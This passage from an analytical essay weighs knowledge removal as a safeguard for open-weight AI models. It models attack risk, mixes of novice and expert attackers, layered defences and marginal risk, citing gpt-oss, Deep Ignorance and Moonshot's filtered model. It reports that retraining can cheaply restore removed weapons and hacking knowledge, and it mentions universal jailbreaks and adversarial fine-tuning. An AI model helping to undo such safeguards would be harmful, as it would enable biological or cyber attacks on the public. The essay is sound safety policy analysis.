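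|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.00 |
| Full model | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.00 |
| Knowledge removed, two days to restore | 1.94% | 5.94% | 3.94 |
| Knowledge removed, three weeks to restore | 1.4% | 5.4% | 3.40 |

The full model adds three successful attacks a year. Removal prevents 2% of those additional attacks if recovering the knowledge takes a weekend, as fine-tuning Evo 2 did in the experiment by Righetti and colleagues. It prevents 20% if recovery takes three weeks, which is closer to the time an expert needed for similar work without an agent.

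Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Several of the assumptions are problematic when the safeguard is knowledge removal.

One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, so safeguards use up attackers' time but never discourage anyone from starting. This leaves out deterrence, the effect that advocates of removal care about most.

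Another assumption is that people make the same requests in the same order however hard the safeguards are to evade. If recovery took 25 weeks in the example, the formula would give only 0.5 successful attacks a year, half as many as in a world without AI. Real attackers would go back to the internet, so the formula exaggerates the benefit of a strong safeguard. Using whichever success curve is higher, with the protected model or without AI, corrects this and brings the figure back up to 1.00.

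The biggest difficulty is that Clymer and colleagues assume the developer stays in control. They claim that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. In one of their simulations, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a company that responds within one month is in time. For an open-weight model, the equivalent event is someone publishing a restored copy. $E_0$ then falls to the time needed to find and download that copy, and the developer cannot respond.

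They also count only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to argue separately that the model adds no serious risk by helping anyone else.

### Which attackers carry the risk

That restriction can determine the result. Suppose 90 novices and 10 experts would attempt an attack with a full model. Removal makes 60% of the novices and 5% of the experts give up, and the others carry on as before. The table applies these dropout rates to two cases with different chances of success. All the numbers are invented.

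| Case | Novice's chance of success | Expert's chance of success | Attacks without removal | Attacks averted | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices carry most of the risk | 1% | 3% | 1.20 | 0.56 | 46% |
| Experts carry most of the risk | 0.1% | 20% | 2.09 | 0.15 | 7% |

If novices account for a share $w$ of the expected attacks, and the chances of giving up are $g_n$ for novices and $g_e$ for experts, the share averted is

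$$w\,g_n + (1-w)\,g_e.$$

In the upper row of the table, $w$ is 75%, and in the lower row it is about 4%. In the lower case, a barrier that made 90% of novices give up instead of 60% would raise the share averted only from 7% to 9%.

Both rows assume that people who give up on the model also abandon the attack, but they might continue the attack using the internet instead. Hong and colleagues' central estimate was that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a laboratory task by 1.42. If people who give up on the model lose only that advantage, removal averts 14% of attacks in the upper row instead of 46%.

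Nobody knows the value of $w$, and it probably varies by subject. OpenAI defines its "High" danger level in biology by the help a model gives to novices, but expects most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. If that is right, removal is more useful in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Obstacles do not simply multiply

The mix of attackers also matters for the argument that removal is one layer among several. Multiplying the shares of attackers who get past each of two obstacles can give a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect.

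Suppose 90 novices each have a 0.1 chance of passing each of two obstacles, and 10 experts each have a 0.9 chance. On average, 18 of the 100 people pass each obstacle. The expected number who pass both is 9, made up of 0.9 novices and 8.1 experts, whereas multiplying 0.18 by 0.18 would give only about 3%.

| Number of obstacles | Predicted from the average rate | True share getting through |
|---|---|---|
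| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 7.4% |

The prediction fails because the first obstacle changes who is left. Nine novices and nine experts get past it, so half of the people who reach the second obstacle are experts, and on average half of the group gets through. If each person's chance $p$ is the same at both obstacles, the share that passes both is

$$\text{mean}(p^2) = (\text{mean } p)^2 + \text{variance of } p.$$

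Here that is 0.0324 + 0.0576 = 0.09. The more attackers differ in ability, the larger the error.

Adding layers still helps, since the second obstacle halves the number of people who get through. But removal that stops 82% of attackers on its own would stop a smaller share of those who had already passed another obstacle. By the third obstacle, nearly everyone left is an expert, and each further layer of the same kind stops only about one in ten of them.

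Fewer people pass both obstacles when the obstacles require different skills. Suppose that, out of 100 people, ten are good at training models and ten others are good at laboratory work. Each of these 20 has a 0.9 chance of passing the obstacle that suits them and a 0.1 chance of passing the other. The remaining 80 have a 0.1 chance of passing each. The average pass rate is still 18% for each obstacle, but only 2.6% of people pass both, which is less than the 3.2% we would get by multiplying the two rates.

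This is the best case for including removal in a layered defence. Removal adds most when few of the people who could manage the laboratory work could also retrain a model. Coding agents could reduce that advantage. If agents gave everyone in the example a 0.9 chance of restoring the model, 16.2% would pass both obstacles, compared with 18% if the developer had removed nothing.

### When another model will do

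In every example so far, the attacker has had only one model. Attackers can switch models, so the danger of releasing a model also depends on how it compares with other open models.

OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers took the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of over $1 million, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, gave it a web browser, and compared it with o3 and three open-weight models from other companies.

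The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to the first question. On the second, it found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

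This reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. OpenAI's comparison probably overstates the danger gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same malicious training. The study also doesn't measure how much friction knowledge removal creates for attackers. Its attacker spent thousands of times more than the published estimates for undoing a filter, so the result shows what remains possible after a serious attack.

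Marginal risk is a weak standard when many developers use it, because small increases add up. If each new open model scores four points above the best existing one, and each developer considers four points acceptable, ten releases add 40 points. The benefit of removal also depends on what other developers do. If five equally capable open models exist, removing knowledge from four of them averts almost nothing when attackers can easily find the fifth. Removing it from the fifth as well then produces nearly the whole benefit. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

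How soon a substitute appears depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Homeland Security News Wire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, a reprint of an August 2025 press release, gives 6 to 12 months. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues wrote that open models might continue to spread the dual-use abilities of leading models within a few months. These estimates don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that open models soon acquire knowledge that was available only in closed ones.

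The benefit of removal depends more on the best open model that still has the knowledge than on the best closed one, because an attacker who switches to a closed model has to get past the provider's monitoring. Suppose removal averts half an attack a year while no open substitute exists. If a substitute is released after three months, removal averts an eighth of an attack in total.

Alternatives to a model with knowledge removed can appear quickly. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had stripped of hacking knowledge, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Meta had released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*, Meta calls it the most capable open-weight model from the United States and gave it extra safety training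 to make misuse harder. If that training left the model's hacking knowledge in place, an attacker frustrated by Moonshot's removal could try Meta's model instead.

Moonshot also made a marginal-risk argument. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company admits its model can still find security flaws, but says it is worse at this than other available advanced models. If those models are open, the release adds little danger, but the removal also averted few attacks. The removal may matter more if they are closed, because providers can close the accounts of attackers who switch to them.

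### What removal costs

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computation for training. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run costs $100 million and a successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage. A similar filter might cost up to $1 million, and it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a successful attack by one in a million. When the possible harm is this large, the cost of computing will rarely be the reason to reject removal.

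Honest users may lose more than the developer does, but the published results look encouraging. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. Some of the filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained even became slightly better at predicting which parts of non-viral proteins touch.

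But tests on other subjects can't detect the loss to people who study the removed one. A vaccine researcher may want a model because it can predict how mutations affect viral proteins. On one set of viral proteins, the predictions of Maiwald and colleagues' largest model had a correlation with laboratory measurements of about 0.26 without a filter and 0.14 with the broadest one.

A legitimate laboratory can restore the model for the same price as an attacker, which was under $80 in that study. A removal that is cheap to undo therefore does little to hinder specialists or attackers who have the skills to retrain the model. It places the most burden on people who lack those skills, including both those who want to make a vaccine and those who want to make a weapon.

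A developer can also put effort into removal and gain little. OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data was not cut in the same way. OpenAI concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins". This is weak evidence against strict filtering, because halving a dataset leaves many documents that repeat the removed facts.

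### False assurance

The AI Security Institute remarked, in a publication about biological models, that developers have cited filtering to justify open releases. Evo 2 and ESM3-open are the best-known examples in that field. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues call filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice" for genome models, but say that nobody knew how robust it was. Developers had adopted it before anyone had properly tested it against retraining.

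According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking-related material from both the model's training text and its practice tasks. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

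The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still succeeded four times out of five, and it outperformed its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the results. The scores are also for the model as Moonshot trained it, so they don't show how much ability an attacker could restore. They suggest that filtering reduced the model's hacking ability somewhat, but they don't establish that the weights are safe to publish.

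Researchers have sometimes encouraged too much confidence as well. In a University of Oxford (2025) press release about *Deep Ignorance*, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper was more cautious, and Maiwald and colleagues later estimated that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

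In a later forum post, O'Brien (2026), the paper's lead author, said that he worried companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and that his own paper might have painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025, he had argued that a model would add little for someone who could search for the information directly. He has since changed his mind, noting that he knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from coding agents. Similarly, a model with knowledge removed could help an attacker use documents they had found themselves.

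Some readers disagreed with O'Brien. One asked which companies were treating filtering as robust, and said they had seen few open-model developers discuss it. Another argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under a famous name. O'Brien replied that Moonshot's model was too capable to dismiss, and that its weak test results were a nuance missing from the headline.

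How much overconfidence it takes to cancel the benefit of removal depends on which attackers carry the risk. If removal averts a share $h$ of the attacks that a released model would cause, and the chance of release was $q$ without removal, the benefit disappears once the chance of release reaches

$$\frac{q}{1-h}.$$

Suppose the chance of release was 50%. If removal averts 46% of attacks, as in the optimistic version of the earlier example, that chance can rise to about 93% before the expected harm increases. If people who give up on the model use the internet instead, removal averts 14% of attacks and the limit is 58%. If experts account for most of the risk, the limit is only 54%.

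Developers can avoid this mistake by attacking their own models first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but thorough evaluation of open-weight models is still unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to evaluating these models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.
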